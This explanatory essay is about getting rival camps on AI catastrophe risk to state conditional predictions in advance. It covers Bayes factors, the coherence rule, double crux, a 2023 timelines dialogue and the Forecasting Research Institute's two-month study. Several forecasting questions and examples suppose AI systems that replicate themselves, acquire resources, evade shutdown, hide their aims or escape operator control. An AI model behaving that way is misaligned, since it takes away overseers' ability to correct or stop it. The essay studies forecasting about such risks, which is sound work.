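# Getting Rival Camps on AI Risk to State Conditional Predictions in Advance

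## What the camps are asked to predict, and why in advance

Well-informed people disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to catastrophe for humanity, with estimates ranging from almost no chance to near certainty. New AI systems have not settled the disagreement, partly because each side can usually explain a system in its own terms after its release. Some researchers and forecasters have therefore tried to get both sides to say in advance how likely some nearer event is and how much it would change their minds if it happened. These attempts include the double crux conversation method, public debates, wagers, and a two-month study in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed.

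*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists some published estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at more than 95%. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), gives 46%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, gives less than 0.01%. The estimates don't all refer to the same outcome, since "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader, but different definitions alone could hardly explain a spread this wide.

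### The two camps

The pessimists, whom FRI labels "concerned", expect AI to become far more capable than people, quite possibly in an abrupt jump, and doubt that society will respond well enough. They include AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its members expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years.

The optimists, or "skeptics", expect slower change and a more resilient world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named one version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, with economic effects that take decades. Some skeptics nonetheless regard a 1% risk of catastrophe as high.

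Survey evidence suggests that these are real clusters of belief. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned 111 AI experts and found that their answers formed two clusters. People who thought of future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that operators could always switch off a misbehaving system. People in the other cluster expected drives for self-preservation to emerge. Only about one in ten of the people Field approached replied, so the survey is better evidence that the clusters exist than of how large they are.

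The camps disagree mostly about the future. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the chains of reasoning in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that opposing speakers on existential risk disagreed over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they differ on how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Later evidence can at least test beliefs of this sort.

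### Why the catastrophe itself is no test

FRI calls the disputed question U, for "ultimate question". In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues worded it as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That means either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

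Waiting to see whether U happens can't settle the disagreement in time. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, the answer will come in 2100, too late for the decisions the forecasts were meant to inform. Survival in the meantime is weak evidence about who is right, because someone who gives U a 20% chance by 2100 and someone who gives it 0.1% both expect humanity to be around next year.

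So the search is for a candidate crux, C: a nearer, observable event whose outcome might change someone's answer to U.

### Likelihood ratios and bits

Suppose a pessimist gives C a 60% chance and an optimist gives it 20%. C is then three times as probable on the pessimist's view as on the optimist's, and this ratio is called the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. If C happens, an onlooker who had trusted the two views equally should multiply the odds between them by 3, which gives the pessimist's view odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability.

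The pessimist gave a 40% chance that C would not happen, and the other forecaster gave 80%. If C does not happen, that ratio of one half moves the onlooker's odds on the pessimist's view from even to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

This kind of evidence can be measured in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. A ratio of 3 is about 1.6 bits in the pessimist's favor, and a ratio of one half is one bit in the optimist's. Ratios multiply across unrelated questions, so bits add. If the pessimist's 60% is right, a question like this one yields on average a little over half a bit in the pessimist's favor. Odds of 100 to 1 are about 6.6 bits, so reaching them would take roughly a dozen such questions. The questions would have to be unrelated, because two test scores that always rise together count for little more than one.

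When both camps give an event about the same probability, the ratio of those probabilities is close to 1, and the event does little to show which camp is right, however dramatic it is. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint 2025 essay, members of the two camps agree that AI systems will match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standardized tests for AI) within a few years. A new benchmark record would therefore be little evidence for either camp over the other.

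All of this depends on when people state their probabilities. If nobody asks for them until C has happened, there is no record that the optimist would have said 20% a year earlier, and in hindsight the event looks fairly likely. If the optimist now recalls a figure of 55%, the likelihood ratio drops from 3 to about 1.1 and the onlooker learns almost nothing. Likewise, if C doesn't happen, the pessimist can recall having put it at 25%. Neither of them need be lying. A probability stated beforehand is worth more because raising the probability of C lowers the probability that it won't happen, so the forecaster stands to lose something either way. Stating probabilities in advance also stops people from choosing afterwards which events to talk about.

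### Two numbers to ask for

A questioner can ask each camp for P(C), the probability that event C happens. An outsider can then use these numbers to compute the likelihood ratio and score the camps against each other, without anyone having to explain how C relates to catastrophe.

The questioner can instead ask for two conditional probabilities of catastrophe: P(U given C), which supposes that the event happens, and P(U given not-C), which supposes that it does not. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to suppose that a question had resolved positively by 2030, then to say how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The difference between the two probabilities shows how much the event matters to that person's own view. FRI used these probabilities, together with P(C), to rank its questions by how much one person could expect to learn about U from the answer, and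 by how much the answer could be expected to narrow or widen the disagreement between two people.

The two requests are easy to confuse, but a question that divides the camps on P(C) can still do badly on the conditional pair. Suppose the 60% and the 20% above are forecasts that AI will write most commercial software by some date. The outcome will make one forecast look better than the other. But if the optimist's low estimate of U rests on a belief that societies recover from nearly anything, the optimist may hold the same P(U) whether or not AI comes to write most software. In that case, the camps would learn who was right about software and still disagree about catastrophe as much as before.

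Scientists who study consciousness have faced a version of this problem in adversarial collaborations, joint studies in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from one such project, explains that every theory has to make a prediction for each experiment. If an experiment does not directly address a theory, the theory may need extra assumptions to produce a prediction, and its supporters then have little confidence in that prediction. Researchers looking for a test on which everyone can predict something can also end up with a peripheral one.

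Rival camps can also make similar forecasts about the near term. In July 2025, several of the people behind Asterisk's joint essay spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held near-term disagreements. To their surprise, they failed to find any because their forecasts for the next few years overlapped too much. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans, is developed and deployed within a decade. Both groups thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* group only barely thought so. Its arrival before then would undermine the skeptics' whole view, but its absence, which both groups consider more likely, would do little to settle the disagreement.

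### The coherence rule

The numbers that one person gives have to fit together:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not-C) × P(U given not-C)

Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one might hold later, each weighted by how likely one is to hold it. A small chance of strong evidence in one direction therefore has to balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. The entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, on the forum LessWrong, notes that this rule is also called the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

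Rosenberg and colleagues give two invented forecasters whose numbers obey the rule, each with a different candidate crux:

| Forecaster | P(C) | P(U given C) | P(U given not-C) | P(U) today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 25% |
| Skeptic | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 1% |

C would be good news for the concerned forecaster, who gives it a one-in-five chance of happening. If it happens, their forecast falls from 25% to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their forecast rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average to the current forecast (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%).

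Under the rule, a person whose estimate is 0.1% can have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, a limit that skeptics with very low estimates may find uncomfortable. To see why, call that chance q and follow each possible future until the estimate first reaches 1%, if it ever does. The estimate ends at 1% or more in a share q of the futures, and at zero or more in the rest. The weighted average is therefore at least q × 1%. Since it has to equal 0.1%, q can be at most 10%, and it can be that high only if the estimate falls to zero in every other future. By the same reasoning, the chance of ever reaching 20% is at most one in 200.

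Joe Carlsmith applies the rule to a pattern he saw around releases such as GPT-4, when many people who had not worried about AI risk became much more worried after trying the new model. If the model surprised them, the change makes sense. But someone who already expects AI to improve that much, and to be frightened when it does, should be more worried now.

The same rule limits pessimists who are nearly certain. Someone at 95% gives a good outcome only a 5% chance, so they can coherently allow at most a 10% chance of ever coming down to 50%. A more moderate forecaster, at 25%, can coherently allow up to a 79% chance of dropping to 5% at some point. This is one reason extreme views tend to break the rule more than moderate ones.

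The rule assumes that people expect to change their minds only by learning things. A skeptic who suspects they will later give in to social pressure can consistently predict that they will become more worried without being more worried now. Answers that follow the rule can also all be wrong, but anyone can use it to check whether a set of answers is consistent. For example, suppose a person puts the risk at 0.1%, gives C a 30% chance, and says that C would raise their estimate to 1%. They have made a mistake somewhere, because the last two answers alone imply a risk of at least 0.3%.

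### What goes on the record

Pre-registration means putting a prediction and the rule for resolving it on record before anyone knows the outcome. It only works once a vague claim has been operationalized, or turned into a question whose outcome a third party could judge. Rosenberg and colleagues, for example, defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. This is more precise than the phrase alone, though a judge would still have to decide what counts as a domain.

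The skeptics Narayanan and Kapoor complain in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that forecasters avoid ambiguity by choosing narrow milestones. Their example is a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on the forecasting site Metaculus, which defined parity by answers to exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor think the definition is so thin that we learn little from the forecast about AI's effects on the world. Their point is fair, and it is the same problem as before, that a question can be easy to judge and still have little bearing on anybody's view of U.

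A complete advance prediction contains an event, a date, a judge, each side's probability for the event, and each side's two conditional predictions, which state how it would update if the event happens and if it doesn't. Public statements usually lack several of these. *AI as Normal Technology* offers predictions that are supposed to show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, but its authors "have not tried to quantify probabilities". A participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls an interview in which Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. That statement has an event, a rough date and the direction of an update. To complete the prediction, Narayanan and a pessimist would have to agree on which tasks the assistant must complete and who judges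 the result. Each would also have to give a probability that the assistant will succeed and write down what they would think about catastrophe in either case.

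## Looking for a shared crux in conversation

People who disagree can look for a candidate crux by talking, before anyone puts probabilities on it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, taught a method for such conversations called double crux. Duncan Sabien explained it publicly on LessWrong in *Double crux* (2017).

A claim is a crux for one of your beliefs if changing your mind about the claim would also change your mind about the belief. In CFAR's example, one person supports school uniforms because they think uniforms keep rich and poor pupils from judging one another by their clothes. Another person opposes uniforms and thinks they do nothing to prevent this. If each would switch sides on uniforms after changing their mind about this claim, the claim is a double crux, and they can look for evidence about it. In the CFAR handbook version of Sabien's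 *Double Crux*, the conversation has succeeded once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about uniforms.

People in an ordinary argument have a reason to hide their cruxes. Sabien describes someone who hides the real one in a list of eleven supporting points, hoping the opponent will waste time on the others. In double crux, both people say openly which beliefs, if refuted, would change their minds.

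### The five steps on an AI example

The handbook's steps are to find a disagreement, operationalize it, look for double cruxes, check them by imagining each side to be true, and repeat. Suppose Ana gives a 25% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and Ben gives 2%. Both think it probably won't happen, but under CFAR's rules a difference in confidence is still a disagreement.

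To make their disagreement precise, Ana and Ben adopt FRI's definition of existential catastrophe, so that neither is picturing a milder disaster. Each then lists their own cruxes alone, because CFAR advises people to do this before hearing the other person's. Ana would worry much less if researchers could reliably tell when an AI system was hiding its aims. She would also worry less if AI systems needed long practice in a new line of work before doing it well, since society would then have years of warning. Ben would worry much more if an AI system stayed out of its operators' control for months, or if AI systems could do unfamiliar work well without long practice.

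Both people listed the claim about practice, and they disagree about it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discuss a doubt much like Ben's: developers have to wait for systems to fail in real conditions before the systems can learn from those failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

Ana and Ben now each imagine being wrong, a step the handbook calls "resonate". Ben pictures an AI system mastering a clerical job within days and finds that he wouldn't be much more worried, because clerical mistakes do little harm. The same speed would worry him in work where mistakes do serious harm. The claim on his list wasn't quite his crux, so they narrow the claim.

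"Work where mistakes are expensive" is still too vague to prevent arguments afterwards. They look for a more specific crux by asking what case would convince them both, and they settle on a question. By December 31, 2028, will an AI system with no training in hospital purchasing have run a hospital's purchasing for 30 days, with no more shortages and no higher costs than the staff had in the same month a year earlier? An auditing firm that they name today will judge the result. If no hospital has tried it by then, the answer is no.

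### The same search in probabilities

The uniforms example treats beliefs as things a person either holds or doesn't. In probabilities, C is a crux for someone whose P(U given C) is far from their P(U given not-C). A double crux needs that gap in both people, and it also needs them to differ on P(C). Here are some invented answers to the hospital question:

| Person | P(C) | P(U given C) | P(U given not-C) | P(U) today |
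| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 60% | 35% | 10% | 25% |
| Ben | 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |

If Ana adopted Ben's 10% for C and kept her other numbers, her P(U) would fall to 12.5%, closing more than half of the 23-point gap between them. If Ben adopted Ana's 60%, his would rise only to 7%. C is a crux for both, but Ana's estimate depends on it more. Learning the outcome might not bring them together either. If the AI system passes the test, Ana's P(U) rises to 35% and Ben's to 11%, leaving them 24 points apart.

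Accepting the same if-then statements, as CFAR hopes people will, amounts to sharing both conditional probabilities. In that case:

Difference in P(U) = difference in P(C) × (P(U given C) − P(U given not-C))

Ana and Ben differ by 50 points on C. For C to explain their whole disagreement, both would have to think it raises the probability of catastrophe by 46 points, which is a large effect to expect from a hospital's purchasing decisions.

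The formula also shows that two people can find a crux without finding a double crux. Ana and Ben might both think that a treaty halting AI development would cut the risk to a tenth, and both give the treaty a 10% chance. The treaty is a crux for both of them, but arguing about whether it will happen can't bring their risk estimates closer, because they already agree on how likely it is.

### The 2023 timelines dialogue

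Something similar happened in *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written conversation that Habryka, Cotra and colleagues published on LessWrong in 2023. Oliver Habryka moderated, and the participants were Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. They disagreed about when AI would become transformative, which is a nearer-term question than whether it will end in catastrophe. Their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

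The most promising crux was transfer, the ability to carry learning over to very different tasks. One participant proposed testing whether an AI system trained on platform games and point-and-click adventures could play a first-person shooter decently after about an hour, having never played one before. Erdil said that seeing a system do this in 2025 would probably shorten his timelines substantially. It would also have moved Cotra toward Kokotajlo's view, but Kokotajlo didn't consider it a crux.

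But when Habryka guessed that Cotra expected such transfer within a decade, she said she was unsure and leaned slightly toward no. Erdil didn't expect it soon either. The two people for whom transfer was a crux therefore disagreed less about whether it was coming than about what would happen without it. Cotra thought developers could get around the weakness by training systems directly on AI research, while Erdil thought such weaknesses could keep AI from fully automating that research for a long time.

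The dialogue did produce numbers. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in six dated stages, and each participant gave a probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 supposing that events had reached each stage. The last stage was AGI itself, and the answers for the rest were:

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a bigger model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
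| Mid-2024: a popular general-purpose assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: millions treat it as a coworker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: does basically all the AI research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |

These are conditional predictions made in advance, and the coherence rule lets a reader use them to calculate the highest probability each forecaster could give the coworker stage. Erdil gave AGI by 2027 a 6% chance overall and a 30% chance if events reached that stage, so he could give the stage at most a 20% chance. The same calculation gives upper limits of 27% for Cotra and 56% for Kokotajlo.

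Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% at the next stage is the largest update in the table, worth about 5.5 bits. It depended on how he read one sentence. When questioned, he said he had pictured the AI doing nearly all the work of running the lab, and that if it did only the research, he might raise his estimate slightly or not at all. A participant warned that the stages were vague enough that it would be tricky to tell whether they had happened, so the dialogue produced probabilities but no questions that a third party could easily resolve.

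In comments from early 2025, Cotra said her timelines had shortened substantially, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take a few hours. Erdil had shortened his timeline from 40 years to 30. Neither cited a demonstration of transfer as the reason.

Cotra had also expected a personal assistant good enough to book her flights by then, and it hadn't appeared. She and Kokotajlo discussed how strongly superintelligence by 2027 should have implied such an assistant in 2024, so they were discussing a likelihood ratio after they knew the outcome. Kokotajlo could at least point to a forecast he wrote in 2021, which put the age of the AI assistant in 2026.

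Some conversations leave less for outsiders to check. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves*, another LessWrong dialogue, Nate told Oliver he doubted that humanity would make much use of extra time before AGI. This made his pessimism clearer, but the two kept parts of the exchange private.

### Ratings and maps

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team looked for cruxes more systematically, using Yudkowsky's list of more than 40 arguments that AGI will end in ruin. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, they rated how much they agreed with each argument and drew up a list of cruxes from the ones that divided them most. These cruxes included whether capabilities will increase smoothly and whether AI systems will become useful for alignment research before they become capable of advanced deception.

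The exercise clarified their disagreements but produced no probabilities or dated questions. The team also noticed that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for risk. Many of these cases were rated "mostly agree" or "unclear", and the team concluded that it should have collected separate scores for agreement and importance. In the terms used here, the single rating mixed P(C) with the difference between P(U given C) and P(U given not-C), and identifying a double crux requires both. Readers also can't reconstruct anyone's overall view, because the team sorted each row of ratings by agreement and left off the names.

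A small team put an interactive map of the doom debate online in 2026, and its users do give probabilities. They divide the future into branches according to whether AI drives the danger, whether it comes from one AI system or several, whether a single dangerous system has an internal model of the danger, and whether that system expects the danger to occur. The site combines the answers into an overall probability of catastrophe. It can also compare two people and show how far their totals would move if one adopted the other's number on a single branch, as in the calculation for Ana and Ben above. Agreement on a branch pushes the totals further apart when the person who is more pessimistic overall is the more optimistic of the two on that branch.

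Critics objected to the choice of branches. One thought it basically irrelevant whether a superintelligence has a model of existential catastrophe, and wanted questions about how fast AI will take off, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take extinction seriously. Another wanted a question about a treaty banning the technology. The team replied that any shared structure will contain parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others. It had built the tree from mathematical statements so that people of every worldview could accept it. This makes the arithmetic easier, but a branch can divide the possibilities neatly without matching anything people argue about or could observe before a catastrophe. The tree therefore produces numbers, but no questions that a judge could settle by a set date.

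### Is there usually a crux to find?

The most developed criticism of the method is Lewis's (2017) argument in *Contra double crux* that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ, because beliefs on such topics usually rest on many considerations of moderate weight. A contributor to the discussion *Death by a Single Cut* gives an extreme case. To stop believing that there are infinitely many primes, they would have to give up on something like mathematics as a whole. Important theorems often have several independent proofs, and refuting one would not refute the others.

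Ana's 25% and Ben's 2% differ by a factor of about 16 in the odds, or four bits. If that difference came from a dozen unrelated considerations of a third of a bit each, Ana could concede one of them completely and only come down to 21%.

CFAR's write-up advises two people who each have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient" to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best. One of its instructors made a stronger point, that many reasons can depend on one background assumption nobody has thought to mention. A person may have many reasons to believe that objects fall at 9.8 meters per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but all of them become irrelevant if the person turns out to be standing on the Moon. Ben, for instance, might have ten reasons for optimism that all depend on people being slow to hand important work to machines.

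Lewis prefers a method he has seen good philosophers use. They exchange their strongest considerations, rank them by how much each could change someone's confidence, and move to the next when progress slows. Defenders of double crux who treat a crux as a matter of degree recommend almost the same method. I think this version is clearly better for AI risk, because a skeptic who moves from 0.1% to 1% has raised their estimate tenfold without coming to believe that catastrophe is likely.

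A lack of trust or time is harder to fix than an unclear definition. CFAR says that both people need to want the truth and feel safe with each other, and warns that asking an angry opponent for the reasons behind their beliefs can sound like a trap. Employers' secrets can also limit what people share. In the timelines dialogue, Kokotajlo thought algorithms still had plenty of room to improve but was reluctant to explain how, so the others couldn't examine part of his case. The dialogue's three hours were also too short for the depth Habryka wanted. One forum commenter proposed that leading researchers from opposing schools spend six months on nothing else, but conceded that their time might be too valuable.

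There is little measured evidence that double crux works. The handbook describes "some preliminary success" but says it "has yet to receive formal study". At one workshop, instructors taught half the participants double crux and discussed with the other half how truth-seeking conversations go wrong. By the instructors' account, the double crux half was noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. But only that half had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, so this habit alone may explain the result. Kokotajlo's later experience is consistent with that explanation. He and others repeated the scenario exercise several times, and participants told them that writing out their own median scenario was more valuable than the discussion.

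## A two-month study of skeptics and concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's study was a longer and more formal search for cruxes that grew out of a tournament in which neither side had persuaded the other. From June to October 2022, the institute's researchers ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and superforecasters, generalists with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments, estimated the chances of threats to humanity, including nuclear and biological ones. They worked together and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI catastrophe more broadly, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried about the other threats, but the difference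 was much larger for AI.

FRI designed its 2023 study partly to answer critics who thought the tournament had been a poor test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that two months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

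### Recruitment and method

The study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. FRI recruited eleven skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. FRI chose them for their written reasoning and willingness to collaborate. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and FRI expected each to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them.

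The groups were less cleanly separated than this suggests, since one concerned participant started at 4% and one skeptic at 3%. Most of the skeptics were generalist forecasters and all of the concerned participants were domain experts, so a difference between the groups could come from either camp or profession.

FRI asked for 3 to 10 hours of work a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, partly because FRI gave the skeptics extra work. They read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, which argue that AI could transform the world this century, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The study was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern persuades skeptics than of whether the skeptical case persuades concerned people.

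Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions, which participants answered in about ten minutes per question. They spent about an hour on each of four more questions, some of them reworked versions of the first 33. All but one of the questions resolve by about 2030.

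For each question, participants gave P(C) and P(U given C). FRI didn't ask for P(U given not-C). It calculated that number from the others by rearranging the coherence rule:

P(U given not-C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U given C)) / P(not-C)

One concerned participant, for example, put U at 30% and gave a 20% chance that several leading alignment researchers would become much less worried. If they did, the participant's estimate would fall to 15%. If they didn't, it would have to be (30% − 0.2 × 15%) / 0.8, or about 33.8%.

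This saved time, but it also passed any mistake in P(U given C) on to the calculated number. FRI dropped 13 answers, 2% of the total, because they were incoherent. Participants would probably have contradicted themselves more often if they had supplied both conditional probabilities, because the calculation automatically makes the remaining answers consistent.

### How far the forecasts moved

The concerned group's median for U fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap between the medians narrowed from about 8.4 bits to about 7.7 bits in log odds.

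The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited how policymakers or the public were responding to AI shortly after GPT-4 came out. A participant who went from 65% to 55% did credit the project, but for making them think more about futures in which AI takes over without immediately killing everyone, a much less optimistic outcome than the skeptics had been arguing for.

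Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose, so the group did not clearly become more worried. Some of the changes concerned the definition of U. One skeptic worked out that a world economy below $1 trillion would mean at least about 85% of people had died, and lowered their forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%.

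Another skeptic revised their forecast because of the coherence rule. On a call, they guessed there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They then realized this might mean the forecast was already too low, and raised it tenfold. They later raised it again, admitting to "very little in the way of logic", and ended at 0.0001%.

Small movements are common when scholars work with their opponents. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), researchers surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% said they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Everyone in the sample had completed a project, so it leaves out collaborations that broke down. Some of the scholars also had new studies of their own to learn from, whereas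 FRI's participants had arguments, each other's forecasts and two months of news.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), describing it as an exploration of the "limits" of adversarial collaboration. The original report's subtitle referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of such collaboration.

### Did they understand each other?

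FRI considered four explanations for the disagreement: the camps hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about matters beyond AI.

To test the first, FRI asked participants at the end to name each side's three best arguments. The answers largely matched. Skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants listed all of these when summarizing the skeptics. Skeptics correctly reported that the concerned group thought alignment was technically hard, that AI was improving quickly, and that developers had incentives to be careless.

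The match wasn't perfect. Two of the skeptics' main arguments were that 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous, and that nobody has shown AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people. Neither has its own entry in FRI's list of the concerned group's summaries, although some individual answers came close. FRI identifies both among the issues driving the disagreement.

FRI's researchers judged the similarity by comparing the answers. They didn't ask participants whether the other side understood them, but some volunteered that it didn't. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, and one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against a failure of engagement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because someone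 can recite an argument without thinking through what would follow if it were true.

### What the camps expected by 2030

If the camps disagreed about catastrophe only because they expected different things by 2030, they should give similar answers for U when both suppose the same thing has happened. The table gives each group's median answers to six of the questions.

| Event by about 2030 | P(C), concerned | P(C), skeptics | Concerned P(U): yes / no | Skeptics' P(U): yes / no |
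| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers have halved their estimates of U | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
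| US economic growth has averaged at least 4% a year since 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each number is the median of its own set of answers, so a row doesn't describe any one person and doesn't have to satisfy the coherence rule. The concerned experts' median for U remains at least 25 times the skeptics' for every event, whether people suppose that it happens or that it doesn't.

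The question about the testing requirement could show which camp forecast it better without bringing their views on catastrophe closer. On these medians, a yes would favor the concerned group's view by 8 to 1 and a no would favor the skeptics' by 4.5 to 1, but neither answer would change either group's median forecast for catastrophe.

Both groups also thought the risk depended partly on instrumental convergence, the hypothesized tendency of AI systems with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources and protection from shutdown. FRI therefore asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing this tendency in different domains. The concerned group gave this a 65% chance and the skeptics 14%, yet the answer wouldn't change the median participant's estimate of the risk in either group. One concerned participant thought such a demonstration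 would be easy to produce. Another said the forecast was close to meaningless without knowing who would decide what counted.

The question about economic growth failed for other reasons. Many participants didn't think 4% growth would be very surprising by historical standards, and many saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk. One noted that large economic gains from AI could be a good sign, because the systems were controllable enough to be useful, or a bad sign, because they were more capable.

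Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't update on it. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The answer would probably push the camps further apart, because both expect a no, which would make the concerned group more worried and leave most skeptics' views unchanged.

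Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among their peers as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up, and weren't planning simply to follow the crowd. That's plausible, but if a skeptic says that worried superforecasters would worry them, we still don't know what would worry the superforecasters. Nine of the eleven skeptics were themselves superforecasters from the tournament, so their own opinions could affect the answer to a question about what superforecasters believe.

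Progress in lethal technology mattered to the skeptics because many of them doubted that anything could kill everyone in a short time, and a technology that could do so would weaken this objection. The answer made no difference to the median concerned participant. But this question too depends on the opinions of superforecasters.

FRI calculated that learning the answer to one of its best questions, about AI replicating itself, would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. No question did much better, possibly because much can happen between 2030 and 2100, because the skeptics' estimates are so low that they can't expect large changes in percentage points, or because better questions exist. FRI also asked about each event separately, so nobody said what they would think if AI evaded shutdown, wrote better AI on its own initiative and interfered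 in an election all in the same few years.

### The question about autonomous replication

The question that did most to bring the camps together was about ARC Evals, a group now called METR that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. FRI asked whether, by December 31, 2030, ARC Evals or a project with similar objectives would conclude that state-of-the-art AI models could devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild". Tests that closely simulated real conditions would count. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, this was the best question for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up was best for only seven pairs.

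Answering the question would reduce disagreement mainly if the answer is no. The concerned group's median for U would then fall from 25% to 22.8% and the skeptics' would stay at 0.1%, narrowing the gap by about two percentage points. Both groups think no is the more likely answer, with a median probability of 75% in the concerned group and 99% among the skeptics.

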